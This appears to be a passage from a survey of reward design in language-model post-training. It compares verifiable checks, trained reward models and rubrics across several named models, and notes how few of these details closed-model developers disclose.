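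| MAI-Thinking-1 | Answer checks and tests | Model judges or trained reward models | Specialists, fine-tuning, then a final round of reinforcement learning |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Program checks | A reward model trained on rankings | Several kinds of reinforcement learning |
| Mellum 2 | Program checks | None in this stage | One source |

Preference models are still in use. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes one trained on public and in-house rankings. Mellum 2's developers used only verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. Because the developers chose tasks of this kind, they didn't have to combine reward sources.

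Published accounts usually leave out details that another team would need to copy the reward. Plesner and colleagues, citing reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi, note that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but these are often only partly documented.

The companies behind the leading closed models disclose less. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on a weighted combination of reward signals, and Anthropic has described faults in its training environments. Neither has published a full list of its rewards and their weights, or how much of its training relies on each of checkers, rubrics and human preferences. Outsiders also can't tell which models act as judges, or what happens when helpfulness and safety rewards conflict.
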